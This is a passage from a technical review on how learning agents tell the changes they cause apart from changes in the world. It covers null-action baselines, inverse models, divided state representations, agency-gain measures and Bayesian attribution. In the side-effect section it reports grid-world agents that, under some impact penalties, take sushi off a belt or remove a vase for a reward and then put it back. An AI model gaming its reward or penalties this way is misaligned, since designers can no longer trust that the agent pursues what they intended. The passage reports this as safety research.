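Wilkins and Stathis tested the method in three simulated environments. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right or leaving it alone. It observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The network recovered both kinds of effect and, unlike the walking robot's model, assigned gravity's constant pull to the world. It also learned that a push immediately changes only the velocities, which is correct because the simulator updates the positions one step later.

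The second environment was the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken tries to cross a road while cars drive past. The agent can move the chicken forward, move it back or leave it where it is, and it observes only the screen. The estimated self-caused change covered the chicken, and the estimated external change covered the cars. The network had no built-in representation of a body, but it could single out the chicken because the agent's actions changed only that part of the image.

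The third test was modelled on Roy and Cullen's experiments with monkeys on a turntable. The agent looked at a three-dimensional scene of moving cubes and could turn its view left or right or hold it still. The network first separated the sideways shift of the whole view from the up-and-down motion of the cubes. Wilkins and Stathis then put the agent on a platform that also turned, so that either the agent or the platform could cause a sideways shift. When the two turned in opposite directions, their shifts cancelled in the image, but the network still estimated both.

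It could do this because the platform's colour showed which way the platform was about to turn. Without such a cue, the best prediction of what happens when the agent does nothing would be an average of left and right turns, which matches neither. All three simulations also had an obvious null action, which the agent could take as often as the training required. The results show that the method works under these conditions, which may not hold for robots outside a simulator.

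### When the subtraction goes wrong

The formula relies on several standard assumptions of causal inference, and each can fail in the room with the thermometer.

"Parallel trends" means the external change is the same whichever action the agent takes. This fails if the heater's switch also closes the blinds. The heater then adds 2 degrees, the sun adds nothing, and the reading rises by 2. The formula gives 2 − 1 = 1, which is the correct effect of flipping the switch. But the agent attributes the remaining degree to the sun, although no sunlight entered the room.

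*DWM* (2026) applies the same comparison within a network's compressed representation of its observations. It defines the world effect as the expected change under the null action and the action effect as the rest, so the two always add up to the total change, even when the world and the action interact. But with the blinds closed, the world effect would still include a degree of warming from sunlight, even though the blinds prevented that warming.

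The second assumption is that there are no hidden confounders, which are unobserved factors that influence both the action and the outcome. Suppose a window opens on half the steps and cools the room by 2 degrees. The agent cannot observe the window, but the draught disturbs its circuits so that it turns the heater on at exactly those steps. On those steps, the background rise of 1 degree, the heater's 2 degrees of warming and the window's 2 degrees of cooling add up to a rise of 1. With the heater off and the window shut, the reading also rises by 1, so the agent wrongly concludes that the heater does nothing.

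Wilkins and Stathis rule this out by assuming that the agent chooses its actions from the current observation alone. They acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic for animals, whose bodies and earlier beliefs also affect what they do. The agent can avoid the problem by choosing its actions at random. If it tosses a coin, the window is open on half the heater steps and half the idle ones. The average rise is then 2 degrees with the heater and 0 without it, which gives the correct difference of 2 degrees. Because the coin sets the action from outside, the action is an intervention.

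The third assumption is that effects stay constant over time. If the heater wears out and now adds only 1 degree, a model that gives equal weight to old and new experience estimates 1.5. An agent that relies on recent experience will correct its estimate, but it must still do nothing from time to time, because the sun's contribution may have changed as well.

### The same moment under a different action

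Even when these assumptions hold, the formula gives averages, while an agent often wants to know what it caused on one occasion. Suppose a cloud passes while the heater is on and the reading rises by 2.4 degrees. The baseline estimate is that the reading would have risen by 1 degree without the heater, but this is an average over all weather and doesn't account for what the 2.4-degree rise reveals about the cloud.

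*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on observed transitions is not enough to answer such a question, because the answer must keep the hidden disturbance fixed while changing the action. In its main example, an agent moves through an unseen current and needs to know where a different heading would have taken it. The proposed remedy is to start from what happened and change only the part that depends on the action. For the heater this gives 2.4 − (3 − 1) = 0.4, so the sun contributed 0.4 of a degree on this occasion. The calculation is exact if the action adds the same amount whatever the disturbance. It would be wrong for a heater that reduces its output in sunshine.

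This kind of comparison also helps an agent learn which actions lead to reward. An agent may repeat a poor action because good luck followed it. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, subtract the reward that the agent would have received if it had acted differently under the same luck. They prove that, under certain conditions, this makes the learning signal less noisy without biasing it. In settings where the world was harder to predict than the effects of actions, their models were easier to learn than ordinary ones and led to better behaviour, because the agent only had to predict how its actions would alter events it had already seen.

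A simulator can replay the same random events with different actions. In *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, Chen, Wang and Li (2026) train a network on these replays, so whatever the outcomes have in common cancels out before the network learns anything. In physics simulations, their model ranked actions better than models that predicted complete futures.

The choice of baseline affects the agent's estimate of how much change it caused, but not its ranking of actions. The lamp raises the reading by 2 degrees more than the heater does, whatever baseline the agent subtracts from both.

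### Doing nothing or doing the usual thing

A common alternative is to compare an action's outcome with the average outcome of the available actions. In the room, the average rise is (1 + 3 + 5) / 3 = 3 degrees if each action counts equally.

| Action | Change in reading | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Heater | +3 | +2 | 0 |
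| Lamp | +5 | +4 | +2 |

Measured against the average, the heater has no effect and doing nothing lowers the reading by 2 degrees. This is a strange way to describe a heater, but Corcoll and Vicente (2020) argue in *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning* that doing nothing can have consequences too. An agent that stands still as an enemy approaches gets hurt, but a do-nothing baseline attributes none of the damage to the agent. They propose comparing the outcome with the most common outcome across all available actions. If four of the agent's five actions would take it out of danger, the most common change in health is zero, so standing still accounts for the whole loss.

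*Did I do that?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) repeats the objection with a bomb and uses the average outcome instead of the most common one. The explosion happens whatever the agent does, so it counts as external, while the avoidable injury counts as the agent's doing. However, the amount of blame depends on how many of the agent's actions avoid the injury. In the example, standing still and moving left both reduce the agent's health, while moving right protects it. If those were the only three actions and the injury took away 1 point, the average change would be −2/3, and standing still would account for only a third of a point. The most common outcome would be the injury itself, so the earlier method would assign no blame.

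Wilkins and Stathis call the objection a conceptual oversight. They agree that the agent gets hurt but say the environment causes the injury, because by their definition the null action has no causal effect on the next observation. Krakovna and colleagues take a similar view of side effects, holding that the default course of events can be bad without the agent having caused it.

That reply is right for an agent that needs to know what its motors or heater do, because the answer should not change when someone adds a lamp to the room. It does not help much with blame, where people care about what an agent could easily have prevented. Some agents also have no action equivalent to being absent. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash.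 Compared with doing nothing, the driver causes the car to survive every stretch of road.

### Infants, mobiles and the causal influence score

Contingency awareness is psychologists' term for noticing that some events depend on one's own actions. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling applied the idea to Atari games in 2012, using "contingent regions" for the parts of the screen that an agent's actions can affect. Finding these regions doesn't show which changes the agent actually caused. A box beside the agent is contingent even while the agent stands still, because a push would have moved it.

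The classic test for infants uses a mobile that hangs over the crib. Experimenters first measure how often the infant moves, then make the movements of one limb set off the mobile, and finally disconnect it (*Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*). Researchers have treated two patterns as signs that the infant senses its own agency. Movement increases while the connection lasts, and after the disconnection it rises further before it falls, which is called an extinction burst. The initial increase is weaker evidence, because an artificial agent with no causal model could also move more and more while the mobile rewarded it. Infants also differ in how they discover the connection. *Meaning from movement and stillness* (Sloan, Jones and Kelso, 2023) reports that this discovery can be an abrupt transition in how baby and mobile move together.

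Xu and Triesch (2025), in *From Kicking to Causality*, built a simulated version of the mobile experiment. Their virtual infant lay in a crib, saw the mobile through one eye and chose at each step whether to move each of 12 joints. The experiment lasted about 25 simulated minutes. The mobile was free for the first 5 minutes, tied to one limb by an invisible rope for the next 15, and free again for the last 5. The infant received no outside reward and had to learn from a signal it computed itself.

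One version of the signal, the causal action influence score, is the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions over what the infant sees next. The first, p(h | a), is the distribution after a particular action, and the second, p(h), is the distribution across everything the infant normally does. The distance measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. An action with no influence leaves the distribution unchanged and scores zero.

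When only the infant and ordinary physics moved the mobile, rewards based on the amount of movement worked as well as the causal score. Xu and Triesch then shook the mobile with a random force of 40 newtons at every physics update. The movement rewards were now high and erratic in all three phases, and the infant learned nothing useful from them. With the causal score, it still learned to move the attached limb.

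The baseline p(h) includes the infant's own habits, so the score depends on them too. Suppose the agent in the room uses the heater half the time and otherwise does nothing. The outcomes +3 and +1 are then equally common, and both actions score 1. If it uses the heater 90 percent of the time, the heater's score falls to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the score for doing nothing rises to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, although the heater adds 2 degrees in both cases. The score therefore measures how much an action stands out from the agent's usual behaviour, so a habitual action can have a large effect and still score low.

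*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) uses a related measure called agency gain, which is the error of a predictor that does not know the agent's action minus the error of one that does. It has the same property. If an agent always runs the heater, its agency gain is zero, because both predictors already expect the 3-degree rise.

Xu and Triesch call the random force a confounder, but it did not influence what the infant did, so it was noise in the sense used for the open window. Their experiment shows that the score can find a real effect under heavy noise. It does not test the score against a hidden factor that drives both action and outcome. Such a factor would make p(h | a) differ from p(h) even if the action had no effect.

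The simulated infant also produced something like an extinction burst, but only after Xu and Triesch added a reward for surprise, which they designed to produce one. The combined reward jumped when the rope came off. Adding the surprise reward to the movement rewards produced no clear burst. The burst thus depended on both a good prediction of what kicking should do and a built-in drive to respond when that prediction failed.

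### Yesterday's lamp

The formula's baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in the latest step, given everything before that step. Suppose the agent holds the lamp to the thermometer in the first step and leaves it there, doing nothing in the second. Over the two steps, the room warms from 18 to 20 degrees and the reading goes from 18 to 24. The reading rises by 1 degree in the second step, as it would after any idle step, so the agent attributes that rise to the sun. The 4 degrees from the lamp are already in the baseline, so the agent's earlier act counts as part of the world.

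In the Cartpole experiment, Wilkins and Stathis also count the cart's velocity from earlier pushes as external. *DWM* likewise keeps past actions fixed when it computes the world effect. This is reasonable for balancing a pole, since the agent has to deal with the cart's current speed regardless of what caused it, but it does not show how much of the present situation the agent caused.

Research on side effects has dealt with this issue directly. There, designers subtract a penalty from an agent's reward according to how far the world departs from a baseline, hoping to discourage needless disruption. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines, which give three different answers for the lamp:

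| Baseline | Reading expected now | Attributed to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 18 | 6 |
| The agent never acted | 20 | 4 |
| The agent did nothing in the last step | 24 | 0 |

Using the starting state as the baseline attributes every later change to the agent, even the sun's movement. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a person who would eat it. Eating the sushi was irreversible, so with this baseline, agents that faced a penalty for making other states harder to reach took it off the belt. With either of the inaction baselines, they left it alone. In the 2020 study, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for keeping future tasks possible, and it interfered with the sushi in every episode. It stopped interfering when they counted only the tasks that would have remained possible had the agent done nothing from the start.

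The baseline in which the agent never acted has a different problem, called offsetting. In another grid world, a vase was heading for the end of a belt, where it would break, and the agent earned a reward for removing it. Under several of the penalties, the agent removed the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Comparison with the baseline correctly showed that the agent had kept the vase intact, but the penalties applied to every effect, including the one the designers wanted.

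Resetting the baseline at every step removed the offsetting but brought back the lamp problem. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so the new baseline includes its breaking. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing more, one with its latest action and one without it.

Wilkins and Stathis suggest the same approach for estimating delayed effects, though they leave testing it to future work. To find the effect of an action n steps later, the model compares taking the action and then idling for n − 1 steps with idling for all n steps. Suppose the heater takes one step to warm up. After one step, the reading is 1 degree higher with or without the heater, so the one-step estimate is zero. After two steps, it is 4 degrees higher with the heater and 2 without it, which gives the correct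 effect of 2. The simulation must run at least as long as the delay. Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency* that any effect arriving after the simulated period is not counted.

Assuming that the agent does nothing after it acts also creates problems. Lindner and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, an agent that jumps would have no chance to prepare its landing. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Because the simulated agent never closes the door, the broken vase counts against opening it, whether or not the real agent closes it later. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

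To detect the effect of a lamp it left on yesterday, an agent has to start from the moment before it turned the lamp on, work out what would have happened without it, and compare the result with the present. Predicting forward from the present will not reveal that effect. The agent needs a record of what it did, because a current reading of 24 could come from a room at 24 degrees or a room at 20 with the lamp on.

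A network can predict its immediate effects well without keeping such a record. Ye trained a small network whose actions changed one of its input signals. The network learned to compensate for its own actions, and Ye also trained it to mark the 50 steps after it stopped acting. A simple classifier reading the network's internal state detected only 12.3 percent of those steps. Ye reports that feeding a trace of the network's own actions back to it helped make this information readable.

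Working back over a long period also compounds the model's errors, and even a perfect model has trouble in a chaotic world. Lifting a finger can eventually change the weather, so a history in which the agent never acted would differ from the real one almost everywhere. Lindner and colleagues take up a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of single histories. Lifting a finger may change which days are stormy next year but barely change the chance of a storm on any given day, so by this measure the agent has had almost no effect on the weather.

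## Network designs that represent the agent's own influence

Wilkins and Stathis estimate an agent's effect by running one network twice, once with the action and once with the null action. That network doesn't have to represent which parts of the scene the agent can influence. Other researchers design networks that do represent this. They use an encoder, a network that turns each observation, often a camera image, into a short list of numbers called a code. They choose a training task that puts information about the agent's influence into the code, or into one part of it.

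| Design | Learns to predict | Needs | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | The action, from the observations before and after it | Observations and actions | Recovers what the agent controls, if it looks several steps ahead in a small, predictable world | Drops things that matter but that the agent cannot affect |
| Divided state | The next code, with the action affecting only one part of it | Varied actions, sometimes idle steps too | Recovers the division under strict conditions | Breaks down when the two parts interact |
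| Ego-Foresight | A later camera image, from the agent's planned movements | Images, actions and often a period of random movement | None | Assigns some of the agent's effects to the scene |
| Paired predictors | The next observation, with and without knowing the action | Observations and varied actions | None | Show no influence if the action never changes |

### Guessing the action from its effects

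An inverse model receives two successive observations and guesses the action taken between them, which is the reverse of a forward model's task. In the room with the thermometer, the agent can do nothing, use the heater or use the lamp. Each of these raises the reading by a different amount, so two successive readings are enough to identify the action.

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train an encoder, a forward model and an inverse model together. Their forward model predicts the next code from the current code and the action. That task has a useless solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same code. The next code is then perfectly predictable, but it contains no information. Researchers call this collapse, and the inverse model is there to prevent it. Training minimises

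forward error + λ × inverse error,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. If every image had the same code, the inverse model could do no better than guess the average action each time. To beat that guess, the code has to contain something about what the action changed.

In one test, the images showed two dots, one that followed the agent's action and one that moved at random. Describing both positions takes four numbers, but the trained codes varied in only two dimensions, which matched the controlled dot. The random dot's position did not help infer the action, and including it would have made the next code harder to predict. An uncontrolled dot that moved predictably would have raised the forward error less, so the random dot was the easiest kind for the encoder to learn to leave out.

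In both versions of another test, a triangle moved and turned, and only the agent's set of actions differed. A second network redrew the image from the code. When the agent controlled only the triangle's position, the redrawn image showed a round blur in the right place. When the agent also controlled the rotation, the redrawn triangle was sharp and pointed the right way.

The codes were also useful for planning. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, the model reached the goal in 84 percent of attempts, compared with 59 percent for a similar model that prevents collapse by forcing the codes into a bell-shaped distribution. The two models did about equally well on three simpler tasks. *EnvRL* (2026) adds the same guessing task, along with next-state prediction, to the training of reinforcement learning agents.

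### What an inverse model discards

Training an inverse model does not require it to keep information about anything the agent cannot affect, even if the agent's task depends on that information. Suppose the room has a light that is green when electricity is cheap and red when it is expensive, each half the time. The agent can run the heater or do nothing. One step later, it earns a point if it ran the heater on green or did nothing on red.

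The change in the reading is enough to identify the action, so the encoder can ignore the light and give green and red the same code. An agent that chooses its action from this code cannot match it to the light, so it is right half the time and earns an average of 0.5 points per step instead of the possible 1.

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) gives a counterexample with the same structure, in which the agent also gets half the best possible return. Training the code to predict the current reward as well does not solve the problem. In the room, the current reward depends on the previous step, so predicting it does not require the code to distinguish the light's present colours.

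A similar problem arises if the goal appears in the observation, since the agent cannot change the goal. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) deals with this by continuing to update the encoder while the agent learns its task. It also suggests adding a separate channel for task information.

Ivashkov and colleagues regard the loss of such information as a feature of their design. Their results may show a milder loss. In a task where the agent pushes a block, a linear readout of the code explained 66 percent of the variation in the block's orientation, compared with 93 percent for the bell-curve model. The agent can turn the block only by touching it, so on many steps the orientation carries little information about the action.

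An inverse model can also encode things the agent does not affect. Suppose the agent has a camera pointed at the sky and always runs the heater when it sees clouds. Clouds in the image then help predict the action, so the encoder may learn to represent them. Ivashkov and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. The model learns what indicates the action, which may include things that led the agent to choose it. Choosing actions at random would remove the connection between the clouds and the heater, as it did for the heater and the open window.

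### Looking several steps ahead

An inverse model that uses only consecutive states can also discard information about things the agent controls. Suppose an agent moves left or right along a corridor with five positions and stays put if it walks into an end wall. If positions 1 and 4 share a code, the model can still identify every action, because the two positions have no neighbour in common. A move between the shared code and position 2 must involve position 1, and a move between the shared code and position 3 or 5 must involve position 4.

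Looking two steps ahead exposes the mistake. From position 2, the agent can reach position 4 by going right twice, or position 1 by going left and then walking into the wall. To guess the first move from where the agent ended up, the model has to distinguish position 1 from position 4.

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a method called AC-State. The network predicts the first action taken between the current observation and one k steps later, given both observations. Training varies k up to a maximum. Among encoders that allow equally good predictions, the method favors the one with the fewest distinct codes. Otherwise, the encoder could copy the whole image, including the background.

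Lamb and colleagues prove that the result matches the part of the world that the agent controls, under these conditions:

- The controllable part has a finite number of states, and each action has a fixed result in each state.
- The agent can get from any of these states to any other within a limited number of steps.
- Everything else changes by itself and never interacts with the controllable part.
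- The agent tries every action in every controllable state, and its choices do not depend on anything outside the controllable part.

These conditions exclude continuous movement and irreversible damage, such as a robot getting permanently stuck. AC-State nevertheless recovered all nine positions that a real robot arm moved among, even though a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys were changing the scene around it. A one-step inverse model merged three distant positions, as the theory predicted. An autoencoder, which learns to compress and redraw the image, merged positions that looked alike.

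Lamb and colleagues' proof wrongly assumed that the model only needs to look D steps ahead, where D is the largest number of steps the agent needs to get from one controllable state to another. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives a four-state world with D = 3 in which the model must look 4 steps ahead to separate two states. The paper proves that 2D² + D steps (21 in this example) are enough unless the world is periodic.

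In a periodic world, adding more steps may never be enough. Suppose an agent on a chessboard has to move to an adjacent square at every step. The squares it can reach in a given number of steps all have the same colour, so guessing the first move never requires the model to tell a black destination from a white one. Levine and colleagues restored the guarantee by using the longer horizon and adding a forward model that predicts the next code. Ivashkov and colleagues' model also has a forward component, but it looks only one step ahead in a continuous world, and they do not claim any of these guarantees for it.

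### Dividing the state in two

Instead of discarding what the agent cannot affect, a network can store it separately. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, divide a code of 192 numbers into a controllable part, c, with 128 numbers, and an uncontrollable part, u, with 64. Each part has its own forward model:

next c = g(c, a) and next u = h(u).

The action, a, appears only in the first equation. One inverse model is trained to predict the action from c, and a second to predict it from u. The encoder is trained to make the second model fail. Another term spreads the codes out to prevent collapse. The agent then plans using only c.

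Byrd and colleagues tested the design by adding coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image without covering the task. In one task the agent had to move a thin two-jointed arm into a target pose. With two rectangles, the divided model succeeded in 48 percent of attempts and the model of Ivashkov and colleagues in 10 percent. The two models did about equally well on the other three tasks with two rectangles. But with 64 rectangles in the block-pushing task, the divided model succeeded in 57 percent of attempts and the other model in 27 percent.

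The division hurts performance in clean scenes. Without rectangles, the divided model succeeded in 61 percent of attempts with the arm, while a plain forward model with the same protection against collapse succeeded in 86 percent. In the block-pushing task, the divided model did better with two rectangles (87 percent) than without them (78 percent). Byrd and colleagues suggest that the clean images contained nothing uncontrollable to fill u, so useful information about the block ended up there, where the planner could not use it. They could read the block's position and angle more accurately from c when the model had trained with rectangles, which supports this explanation.

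The agent's apparent success in the cube task is weak evidence that it could use its camera view, because performance did not change even when the camera pointed away from the robot. The agent commanded the gripper's position directly, so it needed the image of the goal but not its current view. Byrd and colleagues therefore added a task in which the agent had to work out the arm's configuration from the image. When the arm had to come within 3 centimetres of the target, the divided model succeeded in 53 percent of attempts and the undivided inverse model in 38 percent.

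The two equations assume that u never affects c. This fails when a person works beside a robot, because the robot cannot control the person but may bump into them. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) therefore distinguishes uncontrollable features that affect what the agent controls from those that don't. In the room, a window that lets in cold air belongs to the first group and a picture changing on a screen to the second. Lamb and colleagues instead count an obstacle that blocks a robot arm as part of the controllable state.

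The electricity light falls into the same group as the screen because it does not affect the temperature, but the agent needs the light to earn its reward. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) keeps the uncontrollable variables as a separate part of the agent's state, so the agent could still use a variable like the light when choosing an action.

All these methods sort variables, whereas the reafference principle divides the change in a single variable. The thermometer reading is controllable, so it belongs in c, but when it rises by 3 degrees with the heater on, one of those degrees comes from the sun. The temperature of the room and the extra warmth from the lamp would also both belong in c, so even perfect sorting would not tell the agent whether it had warmed the room or only the thermometer.

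### What the data must contain

*IADD-TR* (2026) does divide the change itself, separating the effect of the action from the way the world then changes on its own. In the room, the heater raises the temperature from 18 to 20 and the sun raises it to 21, but the agent observes only 18 and 21. If the agent knows from steps where it did nothing that 20 becomes 21, it can infer the unobserved 20 and find that the heater added 2 degrees.

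The method's proof requires idle steps that end in the same states that follow the action. Here, the agent must have seen the room reach 21 degrees while it did nothing. Seeing only the idle change from 18 to 19 is not enough. The natural change must also be reversible. If a vent brought every temperature above 21 back to 21, the agent could not tell from the final reading how much the heater had added.

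*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) also makes positivity a condition for recovering how the state responds to actions, meaning that the agent's actions must vary within each situation. Suppose an agent always heats at 18 degrees and never at 21. Its actions vary over the day but not at any given temperature, so it cannot use its record to separate the effect of the heater from the effect of starting cold. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) adds that an action's effect must differ enough from what happens naturally. To recover separate controllable factors, it also requires actions that each affect only one of them.

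Records of skilled behaviour may fail these tests, because an expert tends to act the same way in the same situation. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, observe that current AI systems for robots learn mostly from data selected by people, while animals learn by acting. An agent that gathers its own data can try actions missing from its record.

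### Finding the body by predicting its movement

A robot can also look for its own body in the camera image. Earlier methods often gave the network a mask that outlined the robot. *Ego-Foresight* (Serra Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024) removes the mask and relies instead on the robot's body moving in step with its commands.

Their encoder turns a few camera frames into two sets of features, a large one for the scene and a small one for the agent. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, takes the agent features and the planned actions and predicts the agent features some steps later. Another network draws the future image from the old scene features and the new agent features. Because the scene features are out of date, the agent features must supply whatever has moved. They can hold little information, so training favours the movements that are easiest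 to predict from the actions, mostly those of the agent's body.

The network learns little if the robot makes only the few movements that earn reward. Serra Nunes and colleagues therefore often begin with "motor babbling", in which the robot moves at random.

In simulation, the network treated a hammer as part of the agent once the robot had picked it up, because the hammer then moved with the arm. A mask of the robot's original body would have left the hammer out. But when the robot pulled a door open, the network predicted images in which the door barely moved. Serra Nunes and colleagues explain that the door did not follow the robot's movement consistently across attempts.

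The robot did open the door, so the door's movement was a self-caused change. Ego-Foresight therefore finds what moves reliably with the agent's commands, which is only part of what the agent affects. It could also include things the agent doesn't control, such as a conveyor belt moving at constant speed, because their motion would be easy to predict. In one task, enlarging the set of agent features reduced performance, possibly because the network began to predict other parts of the scene.

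The separation still helped robots learn. Serra Nunes and colleagues added it to an existing learning algorithm and tested it on 26 simulated tasks. It improved results on 21 and worsened none, and its advantage over other methods was larger on tasks that required tools. However, the network has to redraw whole images, which takes extra computing time and may use capacity on details irrelevant to the task.

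### Two predictors, only one of which knows the action

A pair of predictors can measure how much the agent's action affects what it observes next, whereas the designs so far change what a network stores. Ye, an independent researcher, built such a pair on a recurrent network with 192 units. Both predictors read the network's internal state, but only one also received the action. The network's input was four noisy, wave-like signals, the first of which also included the network's action multiplied by 2.

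Agency gain is the difference between their squared errors:

agency gain = (error without the action)² − (error with the action)².

Suppose the agent in the room runs the heater on a random half of the steps and otherwise does nothing. A predictor that isn't given the action does best by predicting a rise of 2 degrees, so it is wrong by 1 degree every time. The predictor that is given the action is always right, so the agency gain is 1.

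Agency gain is a poor target for training because it falls to zero when the action never changes. When Ye trained the network to choose actions that would increase the gain, the action became almost constant and the gain disappeared. The network did better when it compared four possible actions at each step and took the one on which the two predictors disagreed most. With this rule, the informed predictor's squared error was on average 84 percent lower than the other predictor's over five runs.

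Ye's disconnection test, or "spike test", checks whether the informed predictor relies on its action input. The action still affects the signal, but the predictor receives a zero instead of the action. The test result is the predictor's squared error during the disconnection divided by its normal squared error. In the main run, this ratio was 17.

A constant action can make this test misleading. Suppose the heater is always on and the informed predictor has learned to use the heater signal to produce its forecast of 3 degrees. Replacing that signal with zero lowers the forecast to 1 degree, an error of 2. If noise normally produces a squared error of 0.04, the ratio is (4 + 0.04) / 0.04 = 101, although the agency gain is zero. Ye found the same pattern, with an average ratio of about 140, in one of the networks whose action had become constant.

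The ratio can also be too low. Before Ye trained the network to choose its own actions, the informed predictor had a large advantage, but the ratio was only 0.95. The untrained network's actions during the test were close to zero, so replacing them with zero changed almost nothing.

Ye describes the disconnection as an intervention that confirms a causal effect. It shows that the predictor uses the action, because it changes the predictor's input, but it leaves the action's effect on the world unchanged. A predictor that had learned a coincidence, such as a heater that always came on when a hidden window opened, would fail in the same way without the heater signal. The effect is real in Ye's simulation because Ye built it in.

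### Using the knowledge and being able to read it

Ye's network accounted for its own actions in its predictions, but a simple classifier given the network's state detected only 12.3 percent of the 50 steps after the network stopped acting. Strengthening the action's effect raised this rate by 1.9 percentage points, and a more complex classifier did worse.

Ye then gave the network one more input, a running trace of its own activity:

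new trace = 0.95 × old trace + 0.05 × size of the action.

With the feedback, detection rose to 56.5 percent, and to 66.3 percent when the network also learned to predict before it learned to choose actions, but many steps still went undetected. The feedback also gives the network much of the information it needs, because after 50 idle steps the trace still holds 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, of its earlier value. The experiment shows that the network can use a memory that the designer provides. It provides less evidence about whether a network could form such a memory itself, partly because Ye's general training method does not pass errors back through earlier steps, which is how recurrent networks usually learn what to remember.

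The trace made almost no difference to prediction. In the runs that measured agency gain, the informed predictor's error was lower than the other predictor's by 80.7 percent with the trace and 81.1 percent without it. The informed predictor could therefore use the current action without the trace, which made past actions readable.

In a separate experiment, Ye tested whether the network would keep a readable sign that it was acting now. This is an easier question because a current action can still show up in the input. Ye trained one network whose actions affected its input and a control in which matched random noise replaced the network's actions. The classifier reached 95.3 percent accuracy on the first network and 91.9 percent on the control. Ye then removed the training signal, froze all the weights and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was still 94.9 percent on the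 first network but fell to 53.9 percent, close to chance, on the control.

Ye concludes that a network maintains a representation of its own action only when this helps it predict. The result fits that idea, but the weights were frozen, so neither network could learn or forget anything in the usual sense. The first network may have kept its accuracy because its input still carried signs of the action. The sign of having *recently* acted was less durable, and accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent when Ye removed the training signal for it.

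These experiments are small. The network has fewer than 100,000 parameters, and the reported figures come from single runs, except in the comparison of ways to choose actions. Ye corrected programming errors in an earlier version of that comparison. Ye also lists twelve approaches that failed, including an attempt to detect when a different agent had acted, which succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

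An agent can subtract its heater's 2 degrees correctly at every step and have no record an hour later that the heater was ever on, so good predictions don't show that an agent can report what it did. Another agent might keep a perfect log of its heater use but never consult it when predicting the temperature, so an accurate log doesn't show that the agent takes its own actions into account.

Ye paired the steps just after an action with sentences such as "i moved", and quiet periods with "the world changed". A classifier used the network's state to distinguish the two situations with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent in a control. This doesn't show that the network could report the difference itself, because Ye trained the classifier to read it and the network never had to produce either sentence. A language model, by contrast, can answer a question about its own output in words.

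## Deciding the cause when the prediction is uncertain

Subtraction attributes to the world any change the forward model didn't predict, which works only if the prediction is accurate. Suppose the agent in the room switches on the heater, predicts a rise of 2 degrees and reads a rise of 3. The extra degree may come from sunshine, but the heater may also have run hotter than usual, or the thermometer may be wrong. The agent has to infer which explanation is most likely.

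### Weighing two explanations

So far the sun has warmed the room at every step. Suppose now that it shines on only 30 percent of steps and that the agent can't see outside. Before looking at the thermometer, the agent gives the hypothesis "heater only" a probability of 0.7 and the hypothesis "heater and sun" a probability of 0.3. These are the prior probabilities. The temperature rises by an average of 2 degrees with the heater only and 3 degrees with the heater and sun. In both cases, the measured rise varies around its average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

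Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by how probable that hypothesis makes the reading, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. A reading of 3 is at the peak of the curve for "heater and sun". It is 1 degree from the peak for "heater only", where the curve has fallen to e^(−1/(2σ²)) of its full height. This gives

P(sun | reading of 3) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × e^(−1/(2σ²))).

If σ is 0.5, the exponential is 0.14 and the probability of sun is 0.76. If σ is 1.0, the exponential is 0.61 and the probability of sun is 0.41. The agent should therefore attribute the change to the sun in the first case and to the heater in the second, although the reading is the same. The more likely cause switches from the sun to the heater when σ rises above about 0.77.

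A less precise prediction is enough to cause this reversal. The scatter combines errors in the thermometer with errors in the prediction, and if these are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add. With 0.3 for the thermometer and 0.4 for the prediction, the total is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Raising the prediction's standard deviation to 0.95 raises the total to about 1.0. An agent should therefore attribute some surprises to the sun if it knows its heater well, but to the heater if it doesn't.

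The agent can average over the two hypotheses instead of choosing one. It then estimates that the sun added 0.76 of a degree with the precise prediction and 0.41 with the imprecise one, compared with 1 degree by subtraction.

### Copying a force on one's own finger

A touch usually feels weaker when people produce it themselves, an effect psychologists call sensory attenuation. The brain might subtract a predicted amount from the sensation, scale the sensation down, or infer that the person caused it and give it less weight.

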